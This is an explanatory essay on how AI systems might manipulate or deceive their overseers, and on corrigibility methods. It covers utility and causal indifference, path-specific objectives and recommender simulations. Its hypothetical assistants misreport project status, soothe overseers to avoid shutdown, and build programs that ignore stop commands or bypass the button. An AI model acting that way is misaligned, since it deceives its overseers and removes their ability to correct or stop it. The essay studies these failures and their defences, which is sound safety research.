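Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour. An agent T believes a proposition φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent S causes an outcome intentionally if the outcome is part of the reason for its policy, meaning that another policy would have served S just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

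All three conditions hold in the following example, where φ is "the project is on schedule". The project is late, and the assistant plans its own work around the delay but reports that everything is on schedule. The overseer does not press the button. She would have done the same if she had seen the finished software, but she would have pressed the button if she had seen the real state of the project. If she had been certain not to press it whatever the report said, a truthful report would have served the assistant equally well.

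An inspector could establish this without finding a model of the overseer inside the assistant, but would need to know how the overseer would have acted if she had seen the truth. The third condition is also weaker than the informal version, because an assistant with no view about the schedule doesn't believe φ and so meets the condition. It can therefore deceive the overseer without knowing that the project is late.

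Manipulation can also work through true statements. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep a person off a plane can tell her about real, recent crashes.

### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses the European Parliament's June 2023 version, which covers techniques "with the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. The final Act of 2024 keeps both alternatives. The distortion must also work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

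If the effect of distorting someone's behaviour is enough, nobody has to show that the system had that objective. But the word "purposefully" still implies some kind of aim, because it describes the technique. Franklin and colleagues propose interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness, and judging intent from behaviour, whatever computation produces it. On that reading, the system needs no explicit model of the person, although a court would need a detailed one to decide how informed her decision was and what she would have decided without the technique.

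The AI Act's harm condition makes its prohibition narrower than the ban on manipulation in the definition of corrigibility, because an assistant that talks its overseer out of pressing the button might do no significant harm for months. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act, though it covers harm that accumulates over time, is also unlikely to prevent the harm of prolonged conversations with chatbots, which can influence people through seemingly insignificant exchanges. It would be just as hard to catch an assistant that influenced its overseer through fifty mildly reassuring weekly reports.

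### What each account requires

| Account | Must the manipulator represent the target's mind? | Must the judge represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes. It intends that she won't notice the influence. | Yes. The judge asks what she noticed and whether it affected her decision. |
| Faulty states (Noggle, 1996) | Yes. It tries to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. | Yes, at least as the manipulator pictured it. |
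| Careless influence (Klenk) | Not if it aims at an action. A link from message to response can be enough. | Yes. The judge asks which messages would show her the reasons. |
| Four axes (Carroll and colleagues) | It depends on the test for intent. Foresight requires a prediction of the result, adaptation does not. | Yes, for covertness and harm. |
| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | Not explicitly. The definition refers to behaviour. | Yes. The judge asks how she would act if she had seen the truth. |
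| Article 5 of the AI Act | Not explicitly, if courts judge purpose from behaviour. | Yes. The judge asks what she would otherwise have decided. |

Every account requires whoever judges whether an act is manipulative to have some picture of the target, but only two clearly require this of the manipulator. A system can therefore count as manipulative under several accounts without being able to tell that it is. An assistant designed to screen its own reports for manipulation acts as the judge, so it needs a picture of the target too.

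### The cuckoo chick

Biologists use the word "manipulation" for influence by animals that may have no model of their target. In papers published in 1978 and 1984, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals are often better understood as attempts to control the receiver than as attempts to share information. Natural selection favours senders whose signals make others act to the sender's benefit. If dogs bare their teeth before they bite, their rivals evolve to retreat at the sight of teeth, because retreating helps them avoid a bite. A dog can then gain by baring its teeth even when it isn't about to bite.

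The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick throws out the hosts' eggs and young, and then needs about as much food as a whole brood of the hosts' chicks. Its rapid begging call sounds like many chicks at once. In a 1998 study, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put a single chick of another species, about the size of a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests. The hosts brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. When the researchers played recorded cuckoo calls at the nest, the hosts brought it more.

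A cuckoo chick's begging call fits the way its warbler hosts decide how much food to bring, but the chick needs no idea of what they perceive or want. Natural selection shaped the call over many generations, because chicks with less effective calls got less food.

The chick doesn't manipulate its hosts on the accounts of Susser and colleagues and of Noggle, since it doesn't intend to hide anything or try to produce a faulty belief. The same is true on Klenk's account if the aim has to be the chick's own. But if the call's biological function counts as an aim, the chick does manipulate its hosts on Klenk's account, because the call works the same way whether or not they have any reason to respond. The chick's aims are irrelevant under a standard based purely on effects.

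One can object that this is manipulation only by analogy. The chick has no plans, and a warbler doesn't weigh reasons as a person does, so there is no judgement for the chick to subvert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a morally neutral sense of the word may suit studies of how organisms affect each other, but says it leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean. People also speak of a pilot manipulating the controls without implying that the pilot does anything wrong.

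The objection is right about the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", and about blame. But the example still shows how an influence can come to fit its target. Unlike the warblers, an overseer weighs reasons. If training fits an assistant's reports to her reactions, as selection fitted the call to the warblers, those reports can subvert her judgement even though the assistant never planned to. Someone who reserves "manipulation" for deliberate acts needs another name for this case, but the overseer still has a reason to prevent it.

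The example also shows that a signal can be targeted even if the sender has no information about the target. That information can be in the process that shaped the sender, as with the assistant trained on its overseer's ratings. Such a sender can't adjust by itself when the target changes. If warblers began to judge the size of their brood only by sight, the cuckoo's call would stop working until selection produced a better signal.

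### Where informing ends

An assistant writing a report has to choose some wording and put something first, and the order affects the reader, but it can still make these choices for a bad reason. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people see their options, argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for the same job out of the door.

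Suppose 40 of the project's 200 tests fail and the June deadline is at risk. The assistant informs its overseer if it tells her this because it bears on her decision, and would tell her something else if the facts were different. It persuades her if it argues that she should let it continue because all 40 failures come from one module, which it can replace in a week. In that case it is trying to change her mind, but openly and with a reason she can check.

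If the assistant lists finished features before failures because its template has that order, its overseer may become more confident than she should be. This influence is untargeted, because neither her reactions nor those of people like her affected the order. The assistant's influence becomes targeted manipulation if it reports only that 80% of the tests pass because a high percentage reassures her or people like her, and if it would use the figure whether or not it helped her judge the project.

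The 80% figure is true, and an honest report could contain it. To tell the two reports apart, we need to know what the choice of wording depended on. One test is to keep the facts fixed and change what reassures the overseer. If the assistant then selects different facts to report, it was probably choosing them for their effect on her.

The test isn't perfect, because a good explanation also depends on its reader. An assistant might define a technical term for a newcomer but not for an engineer, so that each can follow the reasons. A manipulator adapts its report to get the response it wants. Both can use the same information about the reader, so designers who remove that information to prevent manipulation may also keep the assistant from tailoring its explanations.

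## How indifference removes the reason to influence a button

Designers can let an assistant keep its information about its overseer and change what the assistant gains by using that information. Indifference methods do this for one event at a time, such as a press of the shutdown button.

Suppose the assistant expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running, and 2 if the overseer presses the button and it shuts down as told. If p is the probability of a press, its expected reward is

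(1 − p) · 10 + p · 2 = 10 − 8p.

The assistant gains 8 for each unit of probability by which it prevents the press. A soothing report that lowers the chance of a press from 30% to 20% is therefore worth 0.8, and the assistant would give up almost that much reward from its ordinary work to write it. Now suppose the designers add a compensation of 8 to the reward for shutting down:

(1 − p) · 10 + p · (2 + 8) = 10.

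An indifferent assistant gains nothing by changing the probability that the button is pressed. It therefore has no reason to give up even a minute of work to write the soothing report, or to provoke a press with an alarming one.

The compensation has to be exact. Holtman shows this with the car factory, in runs where one act of lobbying moves the button press by 0.6 of a step. Petrol cars earn 2 points each before the press, and he varies what an electric car earns afterwards. At 2 points, the agent never lobbies, and the public presses the button after step six. At 1.5 points, the agent lobbies and delays the press by three steps. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press, which happens after step five.

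### Letting the system calculate the compensation

A compensation of 8 stops working as soon as the values change. If the assistant finds a faster way to fix bugs and running becomes worth 15, it again has a reason to prevent a press, because doing so gains it 5. The designers could instead set the amount when someone presses the button, but Holtman points out that the agent could then lobby them about it.

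*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) instead derives the correction from the system's own utility function. In its scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Ordinarily, an AI that planned to turn against people would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. The person could then still destroy it. To set the two values equal by hand, the designers would need to know how much the AI valued turning against people, and if they knew that, they could remove the motive. Armstrong's correction requires them only to modify the utility function, not to understand it.

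Soares and colleagues put a version of this correction into their three-step model. Write N for the reward from normal work, S for the reward that favours shutting down, and a for the system's first action. The combined reward is

- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + f(a), if somebody does

where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E[N | no press, a] is the normal reward the system expects if it takes action a and no press follows. This term in f(a) makes up for the reward lost when a shutdown prevents work. The other term subtracts the reward the system expects for shutting down, so that it doesn't gain by provoking a press. In the example, f(a) is 10 − 2 = 8.

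The system still shuts down after a press, because f(a) is fixed by then and only S can affect the system's choice. Suppose f(a) is 8, and ignoring the press scores 0 on S while shutting down scores 2. The total is then 0 + 8 for ignoring the press and 2 + 8 for shutting down.

Before a press, the system's behaviour follows from a cancellation. If a press follows action a, the system expects to earn

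E[S | press, a] + f(a) = E[N | no press, a].

The system expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it picks the first action with the highest E[N | no press, a], whatever the probability of a press. Until the button has been pressed or the chance to press it has passed, the system acts exactly like an ordinary system that is certain nobody will press it. In tasks with more steps, the system needs a separate correction for each possible history of actions and observations.

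### Indifference as a kind of ignorance

A system that acts as though a button press were impossible may still know that one is likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a coin. One agent is convinced that the coin will land tails. Another knows that the coin could land either way, but receives a fixed reward if it lands heads, whatever the agent has done. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it expects to win and the second because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

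The two agents make the same choices because the first ignores every course of events that includes heads and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling divides the value of every policy by the same number, the probability of tails, so it doesn't change which policy is best. This argument works only if the agent can't affect the probability of heads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event unriggable, but an overseer's decision to press a button after reading a report is riggable.

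So indifference matches ignorance only in the choices it produces. An assistant with no information about its overseer can't work out which report would soothe her. An indifferent assistant might work it out, and might correctly estimate a 90% chance that she'll press the button, but it has nothing to gain from changing that chance by soothing her.

The same disregard for the press leads an indifferent assistant to accept terrible bets. It would take a deal in which it gained 0.01 points if the overseer didn't press the button and lost 1,000 if she did. The loss lowers what it expects to earn from shutting down, but its compensation rises by the same amount and cancels it out.

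### No reason to stay stoppable

Creating a subagent (another program or machine that acts on the system's behalf) can be a bet of this kind. Soares and colleagues describe a system that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so would make its normal work even slightly worse.

Suppose our assistant starts programs that run overnight. Making them obey a stop command lowers the score for normal work by 0.01 points. If they ignore the command, they keep changing the code after the assistant has shut down, which scores −100 under S.

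| Overnight programs | Value if no press | Value of S if pressed | Compensation | Total under utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the stop command | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignore it | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The assistant builds programs that ignore the command. Designers can't fix this by making S harsher, because the compensation cancels any penalty they add. The assistant also has no reason to maintain its own shutdown mechanism if the mechanism matters only after a press. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a stricter goal, a system that is motivated to preserve the switch and its effect even when it can modify itself.

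The time at which the system calculates the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which one system in ten has a sign error in its reward. In half of those cases, the error leads the system to do something that loses the human 50 points. These losses average 2.5 points across all games, and the human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive average. If the system must obey a shutdown command, she can average 0.9.

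Carey then gives the system an option to avoid the situation in which the button works. He sets the compensation to whatever the system would expect to earn from that situation onwards if it kept running. This makes the system indifferent to a press once it is in that situation, but not to whether it enters it. The system leaves the button in place if bypassing it would earn slightly less, but bypasses it if that would earn slightly more, for example because the button's hardware is useful for something else. In that case, the human can no longer achieve a positive average.

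### Managing the news

Another flaw in the formula again gives the system a reason to influence people. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press, a] is 10, and the system builds the arm. The arm removes the bad outcomes from the cases that count, without changing the coin. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

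An overseer can take the place of the arm. Suppose good and bad weeks are equally likely, and a good week is worth 10 to the assistant and a bad week 0. If the overseer is as likely to press the button after a good week as after a bad one, the assistant's score is 5, whether that likelihood is 10% or 90%. If she presses it after 20% of good weeks and 60% of bad ones, two thirds of the weeks without a press are good, so the score rises to 6.67.

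The assistant therefore gains nothing by changing how often she presses the button, but it can gain by changing when she presses it. For example, it could set up a report template in advance that exaggerates problems in bad weeks and hides them in good ones. Soares and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which people would try to shut the system down after what it regards as very good news. The system then has an incentive to change the people so that they no longer react that way.

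Armstrong's original paper recommends attaching the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. He also wants to avoid dividing zero by zero, which could happen if the AI worked out that one of the outcomes was impossible. Because a quantum event is independent of the coin, the AI learns nothing about how the coin landed when the event doesn't happen, whereas it usually could learn something from a person not pressing a button, since people press buttons for reasons.

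### Scoring both states of the button

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem. The system would ask what would happen if the button were set to "unpressed", whatever else was going on, instead of considering only the cases in which nobody happens to press it. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, analyses a design that does this, now called causal indifference. It scores each policy by

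E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

The word "do" means the state of the button is set from outside. Taylor's version assigns adjustable weights to the two parts, and putting nearly all the weight on the first produces a variant of utility indifference.

She explains the idea with a hidden three-sided die. Two of the sides are very rare and equally likely. On the first, an invisible mechanism holds the button up, and on the second, it pushes the button down. On the third, the button works normally. The system earns N only in the first case, S, which rewards shutting down, only in the second, and nothing in the third. It can see the button but not the die. It gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because the mechanism fixes the button's position in both cases where the system can earn anything. When it sees the button pressed, it can earn something only in the second case,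 by shutting down.

This fixes the bet on the overnight programs. Programs that obey the stop command now give the assistant 9.99 + 2 = 11.99, while programs that ignore it give 10 − 100 = −90. The change also fixes the coin example, because holding the button up doesn't affect how the coin lands. With or without the arm, the expected value of normal work is 5.

The repair doesn't protect the connection between the overseer and the button. In the cases that count, the die has already set the button, so it makes no difference whether the overseer could have set it herself. If the wire from the button to her desk broke, the system would have no reason to fix it. Carey and Everitt note that the system also has no incentive to inform her properly.

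Taylor's title refers to two further problems. One is that the system still makes bad bets, because it acts as though whether the button gets pressed were unrelated to whether anyone is pushing it. Other agents can exploit this.

The other problem concerns what people do when the button fails. In the cases where the die holds the button up, someone may push it, see that nothing happens, and try to stop the system by other means (Taylor's example is bombs). Suppose there is a 30% chance that our overseer pushes the button, finds that it doesn't work, and cuts the power, which reduces the assistant's reward from 10 to 2. The first part of its score is then

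0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 2 = 7.6.

A report that soothes her enough that she never reaches for the button raises this to 10. The assistant again has a reason to manipulate her, even though it is perfectly indifferent to the button. Taylor considers telling people not to resist if the button fails, but calls the idea brittle and unrealistic.

### Which arrow the methods cut

In a causal influence diagram, a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could earn more reward when that variable responds to a different decision while everything else responds to the actual one. Suppose the assistant writes an honest report, but the button responds as if it had written the soothing one, so that the chance of a press is 20% instead of 30%. An ordinary assistant's expected reward rises by 0.8, so it has an incentive to control the button. With the compensation of 8, its expected reward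 doesn't change, so it has no such incentive.

In the diagram, such an incentive requires a directed path, or chain of arrows, from the decision through the variable to the reward. For an ordinary assistant, the path is

report → overseer's belief → button → shutdown → reward

Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference and causal indifference in the same way, as objectives that leave out the system's influence on the human's request. In this diagram, that removes the arrow into the button:

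report → overseer's belief     (button set from outside) → shutdown → reward

Utility indifference sets the button to "not pressed", while causal indifference scores both settings. The drawing is only approximate for utility indifference, which selects the cases where nobody presses the button. Selecting those cases changes the odds of anything that affects the press, such as the coin.

The cut is only in the objective. In the world, the report still affects the overseer's belief, which affects whether she presses the button, so the assistant can influence a press as a side effect.

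The overseer's belief also loses its path to the reward. The assistant has no incentive to control what she believes, even though neither method mentions beliefs. This is the best case for the view that a system can be kept from manipulating someone without representing her. But it holds only if her belief has no other route to the reward. If she also decides how much computing power the assistant gets, there is a second path:

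report → overseer's belief → computing power → reward

Taylor's resistance problem involves the same kind of path, but through the power cut instead of the button. Designers could try to make the system indifferent to events like the power cut too, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

### Later versions

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe methods that make the reward depend on an event the system can't influence. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point if it asks for ID, or if one of the rare human checks catches a mistake. It therefore gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks.

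One solution, the policy counterfactual, rewards the robot for serving drinks according to whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Another, the causal counterfactual, counts only drinks served to customers whose ID a human happened to check, and bases the reward on the result of that check. Under both, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

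Under the policy counterfactual, our assistant could respond to whether the overseer would have pressed the button if she had received only the raw test results, rather than to whether she actually pressed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against this method where people need actual control. Under the causal counterfactual, the system does respond to the real event. But this method, like Taylor's die, rewards the system only in selected cases, so it probably has the same problem when people resist by other means.

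Researchers disagree about how much of the shutdown problem these methods solve. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an earlier design for systems that learn their values from people and would otherwise try to steer what they are taught. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with subagents but still leads to bad gambles. Holtman's safety layer builds on both papers. He claims that it meets all five conditions set by Soares and colleagues and a sixth of his own, and that it gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. His proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" universes, in which nothing is strong enough to break the safety features.

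In a comment on another author's draft, Holtman calls the design by Soares and colleagues a failed attempt and says Armstrong and O'Rourke have a correct one. He may be right about the button. But the conditions his proof meets don't cover everything people want from corrigibility. Holtman says his own follow-up paper describes an agent that satisfies all of them and is still less corrigible than one would like.

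A successor, Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), extends the aim from one button to any change of goal at any time. Its method transforms a goal into one that accepts such updates, and the paper reports that this worked in a prompt-level experiment. Because a system may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, the paper proposes combining the method with incentives for caution.

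The paper also assumes that a system's goal doesn't itself change how the world responds. Armstrong raised a related worry in 2010. He expected a self-improving AI to keep its indifference unless, for example, another agent threatened to blow up indifferent AIs.

### What the system has to represent

| Method | What the system must represent |
|---|---|
| Fixed compensation | Whether a press has happened |
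| Utility indifference | What it expects to earn with and without a press, and which other events tend to accompany a press |
| Causal indifference | What would follow from each state of the button, however it came about |
| Policy counterfactual | How likely a press would have been if the system had followed its default policy |

The list contains no beliefs, goals or feelings. Fixed compensation and causal indifference only require the system to represent the button as a physical event. The formula for utility indifference doesn't include the probability of a press, although it does require that a press and its absence both be possible. The policy counterfactual also requires the system to predict how the overseer would respond to a report it didn't send. The system could make that prediction from a record of past reports and presses, without a model of what she thinks.

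Any calculation has to use the system's own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist on this for all their methods because the designers' estimates may differ from the system's. If the designers believe that running is worth 10 and the system believes it is worth 12, the designers' compensation of 8 still lets the system gain 2 for each unit of probability it shifts toward running.

These methods can also work when the system has a model of the overseer. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the indifference persists even if the system is much more capable than the people who control it. A detailed model of the overseer gives the system no reason to influence the button if the method has removed every gain from doing so. But the system can still use that model wherever the overseer's beliefs affect its reward in some other way.

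The methods also provide no way to check whether the overseer's decision is good. Carey and Everitt prove that both forms of indifference can lead to safe shutdown behaviour, but their proofs assume that an indifferent system leaves her able to recognize when she should stop it. They also give an example where this assumption fails and a system using either method chooses to manipulate her.

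## Influence without an incentive to influence

An assistant that gains nothing from its overseer's beliefs can still change them, and it can push them in the same direction every week. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this problem in 2021 when they criticized the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of for her actual clicks. Under the redesign, changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward, but the posts still affect her opinions.

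### The click example and the authors' reply

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of angry political posts and 20% of gardening posts, and each angry post makes her a little angrier. An ordinary recommender has two incentives to show her angry posts: she already clicks on them more than on gardening posts, and seeing them will make her click on them even more later. The redesigned recommender has only the first incentive, but that is enough for it to show her the angry posts, so she still becomes angrier. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the same problem with persuasive videos that a user prefers to click on even before they change her preferences.

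The redesign helps when the two reasons conflict. Suppose the user initially clicks on 35% of gardening posts, but would click on 60% of political posts once she was angry enough. An ordinary recommender might still show her political posts because of that higher eventual click rate, while the redesigned one would show her gardening posts.

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that picks each new player's first opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon caused the loss, and buy one. To stop the game from exploiting this, its designers score each choice of opponent by what the player would buy if their ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

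This works if the opponent carries either a plain sword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The player learns the same thing about fighting from both, so only the ranking differs. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it ranks maces higher and also learns something about how to use one. These changes always occur together, so the game has no data on players who have learned to use a mace but still rank the weapons as before. Its predictor can therefore fit the data equally well by predicting purchases from the ranking or from the skill. If it uses the skill, restoring the old ranking doesn't change its predictions, and the game keeps choosing opponents with maces.

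Two variables have mutual information when knowing one helps to predict the other, as with the player's ranking and skill. The overseer's knowledge of a feature and her confidence in the project could be related in the same way. When our assistant opens a report with an impressive new feature, she learns about the feature and also becomes more confident in the project. If a model attributes her later approval to what she knows about the feature, holding her confidence fixed in the calculation doesn't remove the gain from impressing her.

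The researchers behind the recommender paper agreed that a system can influence a variable even if it has no control incentive over it, especially if the variable is statistically related to the reward. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than that, because a system could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researchers accepted that there might be subtleties.

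Carey and colleagues had already raised part of the objection in their 2020 paper, warning that the absence of an incentive matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy. They suggested predicting clicks with a model that treats posts as independent, or one that learns from users who have each seen a single post, so that the predictions don't include the effects of changed opinions.

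The new name makes the concept clearer, but designers still need to know how a system will affect people it has no incentive to change.

### Impact incentives

Carey's 2024 thesis contains an extended version of *Agent Incentives*, which adds a concept that includes side effects, the impact incentive. It concerns the variables that a system will affect, "intentionally or otherwise". The formal definition compares a variable under an optimal policy with the same variable under a baseline policy. The analyst chooses the baseline, a way to measure distance, and a threshold c. A system has an impact incentive over a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

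E[distance(W under π, W under the baseline)] > c.

The assistant in the earlier example earns reward for short reports and leaves out setbacks because they take longer to explain. Suppose the overseer would give the project a 60% chance of finishing on time after reading full reports, and 75% after reading the shortest ones. If full reports are the baseline and the threshold is 10 percentage points, the assistant has an impact incentive over her estimate. It has no instrumental control incentive, because her estimate doesn't affect its reward.

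If an equally short report would have left her estimate at 60%, the assistant has no impact incentive, since the definition requires her estimate to change under *every* optimal policy. The assistant might still write the misleading report, because both reports earn the same reward.

A diagram with a single decision permits an impact incentive exactly when one chain of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and one runs from the decision to a reward. The two chains can be separate:

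report → length → reward

report → overseer's belief

Nearly every assistant that earns reward for reporting to a person meets this condition, so the diagram can seldom rule out an impact incentive over the person's beliefs, and someone has to measure the effect. The result depends on the baseline. Any informative report changes the person's estimate compared with silence, so an impact incentive isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

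Whether an influence counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on how much of the system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an example about a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole learner, it can have an instrumental control incentive over future states of the world that bring reward. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on those states is a side effect, because its goal is the estimate, not the reward. The physical system is the same either way, and its influence on the future may be just as finely tuned.

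Suppose our assistant always sends the report with the highest learned score, and past reports scored highly when they soothed overseers into leaving it running. In the second drawing, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive over its overseer's beliefs, but its reports will still soothe her.

### Delicate state and stability

If side effects are unavoidable, designers need to know when they are harmless. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses this by dividing the world into delicate and robust parts. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The paper's main example is a person's political beliefs.

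They give five reasons why a state might be hard to write a reward for:

- Its possible values have no clear ethical ranking, or it would be wrong to impose one.
- A ranking exists, but the designers can't be trusted to describe it.
- The system could disable whatever enforces the reward.
- The law forbids such a reward, as it might if a trading system earned reward for moving a market price.
- The designers want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

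An overseer's estimate of how many tests fail has a correct value, so designers could reward the assistant when the estimate is accurate. But if the assistant earns reward for bringing her to a particular verdict on whether the project should continue, she can't act as a check on it.

Even when the reward leaves out the delicate state, the assistant has an incentive to control the overseer's confidence if that confidence affects how much computing power the assistant gets.

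Removing that incentive makes the assistant safe only if her beliefs are also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at them is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but easy to harm on purpose to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it at random or use it as a mallet. In their example from computer security, a program makes users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A secret password would protect against both. Their method is meant for cases like the typed phrase, where accidents are unlikely to do harm but deliberate action easily could.

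### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective gives a system credit only for effects that reach the reward by permitted routes. The designers divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part Z, and choose a default action ā, such as sending the overseer the raw test results. They estimate how Z would develop after the default action, and write the result as Z(ā). Then they score every other action a as though Z had developed in that way:

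- ordinary score: U(a, Z(a))
- path-specific score: U(a, Z(ā))

In both cases, U is the total reward, and the action has its normal effect on everything outside Z. The calculation also depends on the system's later actions, so the designers supply the policy they expect it to follow.

In the earlier example, the assistant earned 10 if it kept running and 2 if the overseer stopped it, and a soothing report lowered the chance of being stopped from 30% to 20%. Suppose writing the soothing report also reduces the assistant's earnings by 0.5 because of lost work.

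| Report | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 2 = 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Soothing report | 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 2 − 0.5 = 7.9 | 7.6 − 0.5 = 7.1 |

An ordinary assistant sends its overseer a soothing report, but one with the path-specific objective sends her the raw results, because writing a soothing report would take more work without raising its score.

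Carey describes causal indifference as a kind of path-specific objective. With causal indifference, the designers hold the button fixed, so the assistant can still gain from the overseer's beliefs by other routes. If they hold her beliefs fixed instead, they close every route that passes through those beliefs, without having to list the decisions that depend on them. But they have to identify her beliefs as a variable and estimate their value, which indifference to a button doesn't require.

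The objective doesn't require the assistant to keep her beliefs constant or to influence them as little as possible. If the soothing report took no work, both reports would score 7.6, and the assistant might send either. The objective also leaves out the benefits of informing her. If the assistant spent an hour explaining a hidden security hole, and the only benefit were her better decisions afterwards, the explanation would score worse than saying nothing. Designers who want a helpful report have to reward its contents separately, for example by checking that it lists every failed test.

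### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short one, or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
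| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, earning a total of 10. To apply a path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate state and score every action as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, because the calculation still treats the short path as blocked. The agent takes the long path and earns 1.

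If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent sees this before its next decision and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. Its average reward rose to 1.43. They also calculated a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for each barge. The agent averaged 0.9 on that score, compared with −1 for an ordinary agent that barges deliberately.

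In this simple world, designers could add the penalty of 11 to the reward and wouldn't need a path-specific objective. The method is for cases where they can't write down such a penalty. For example, nobody has a list of the sentences that would amount to barging an overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that the agent adapts after an accident, since an agent that never took the short path would do worse on the corrected score. Adapting is less welcome when the accident misleads an overseer. If a clumsy sentence has convinced her that all the tests pass, the assistant will use the freedom her mistaken belief gives it, and the path-specific objective gives it no reason to correct her.

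### The recommender simulation

Unlike the barging agent, a recommender can't reach its goal without touching the delicate state, because every post it shows may affect its users' preferences. To study this case, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike had built to test learning systems for hidden incentives.

The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A table of preferences gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. At every step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and earn 1 point per click. Users who click become more loyal, which makes their type more likely to appear again. The simulation also assumes that users become more interested in whatever type of article they see.

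The networks learn from clicks for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Without any correction, the recommenders gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as robust, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed the scores that decide which networks survive, so that a network gained nothing from any change it caused in preferences. They tried three ways to estimate what the preferences would have been without the network's influence, and ran the simulation with 100 random seeds.

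All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. The correction added less than 15% to the training time.

Some drift remained even without an incentive to cause it. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations changed them more, because a recommender that predicts well repeatedly shows a user the same topic, which strengthens her interest in it.

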